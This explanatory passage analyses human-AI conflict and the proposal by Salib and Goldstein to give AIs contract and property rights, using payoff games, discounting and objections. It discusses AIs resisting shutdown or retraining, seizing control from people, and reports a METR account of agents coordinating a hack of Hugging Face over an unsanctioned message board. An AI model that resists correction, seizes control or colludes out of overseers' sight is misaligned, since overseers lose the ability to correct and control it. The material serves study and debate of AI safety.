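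Jerusalem is a standard example of something that two sides want and neither will trade away. Land, energy and computing power are much easier to divide. Control over an AI's off switch is harder to divide, because whoever gets it also gains power over the other side. In principle, the two sides could draw lots for something indivisible, with odds that matched their chances of winning a war. But the loser would then have to give it up, so they would face the commitment problem again.

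A war between people and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared civilians, stopped at a coastline or refrained from using nuclear weapons because each expected the other to do the same. Goldstein notes that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, which would leave fewer obvious limits for both sides to observe.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

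Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to keep the peace through many small deals. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. At present, a company can shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, which gives the AI a strong reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects people to stop it from pursuing its goals.

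Salib and Goldstein illustrate this conflict with invented payoffs. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing power for a new vaccine. If each trade brings each side 3, then 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, which makes peace more valuable than a successful attack.

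This result depends on the parties' patience. If they value future gains less than present ones, more trades are not always enough, though Salib and Goldstein write that they generally would be. With a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of only 3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000. Larger or more frequent trades could solve this problem.

Each side also has to trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar choice between trusting an AGI and trying to shut it down first. In that model, conflict is the only stable outcome if the AGI has an incentive to seize control.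 Contract rights would therefore need to make peace clearly more valuable to the AI than seizing control, and people would need to know that the rights had done so.

Salib and Goldstein support their proposal with evidence from human trade. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Muslim merchants in the Indian cities had overseas connections that Hindus could not easily copy, whereas AI may learn to provide whatever people have to sell.

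People might still be able to sell their work, depending on what the AI was short of. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take people's supply, since people need energy too and would do less with it than the AI would. Salib and Goldstein also speculate that an AI trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs.

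Mohseni objects that the gains from trade with people disappear as AI stops needing them, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal would fail when people had the least protection. Salib and Goldstein partly agree, since they exclude AIs that could destroy humanity with almost no loss to themselves and had nothing to gain from people. But they expect it will be a long time before even very capable AIs reach that point, because war would put the AIs at some risk and destroy things they wanted.

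Another objection is that AIs with property and contract rights could get rich and then buy the means to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein answer that the law could stop recognising those rights for AIs that used their wealth this way. They would also deny AIs any general right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. These limits would work only while people, or AIs acting for them, could enforce them.

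Courts would also need to know whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, so a court might not be able to find the AI that broke a contract. They propose corporations that people own and AIs run. The AIs would need the corporation's money and computing power to pursue their goals, which would give them a reason to keep it out of legal trouble.

Enforcement would be easier if AIs monitored one another instead of acting as a bloc. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how separate OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Those agents all belonged to one company, though, and AIs with different owners and goals might find it harder to cooperate.
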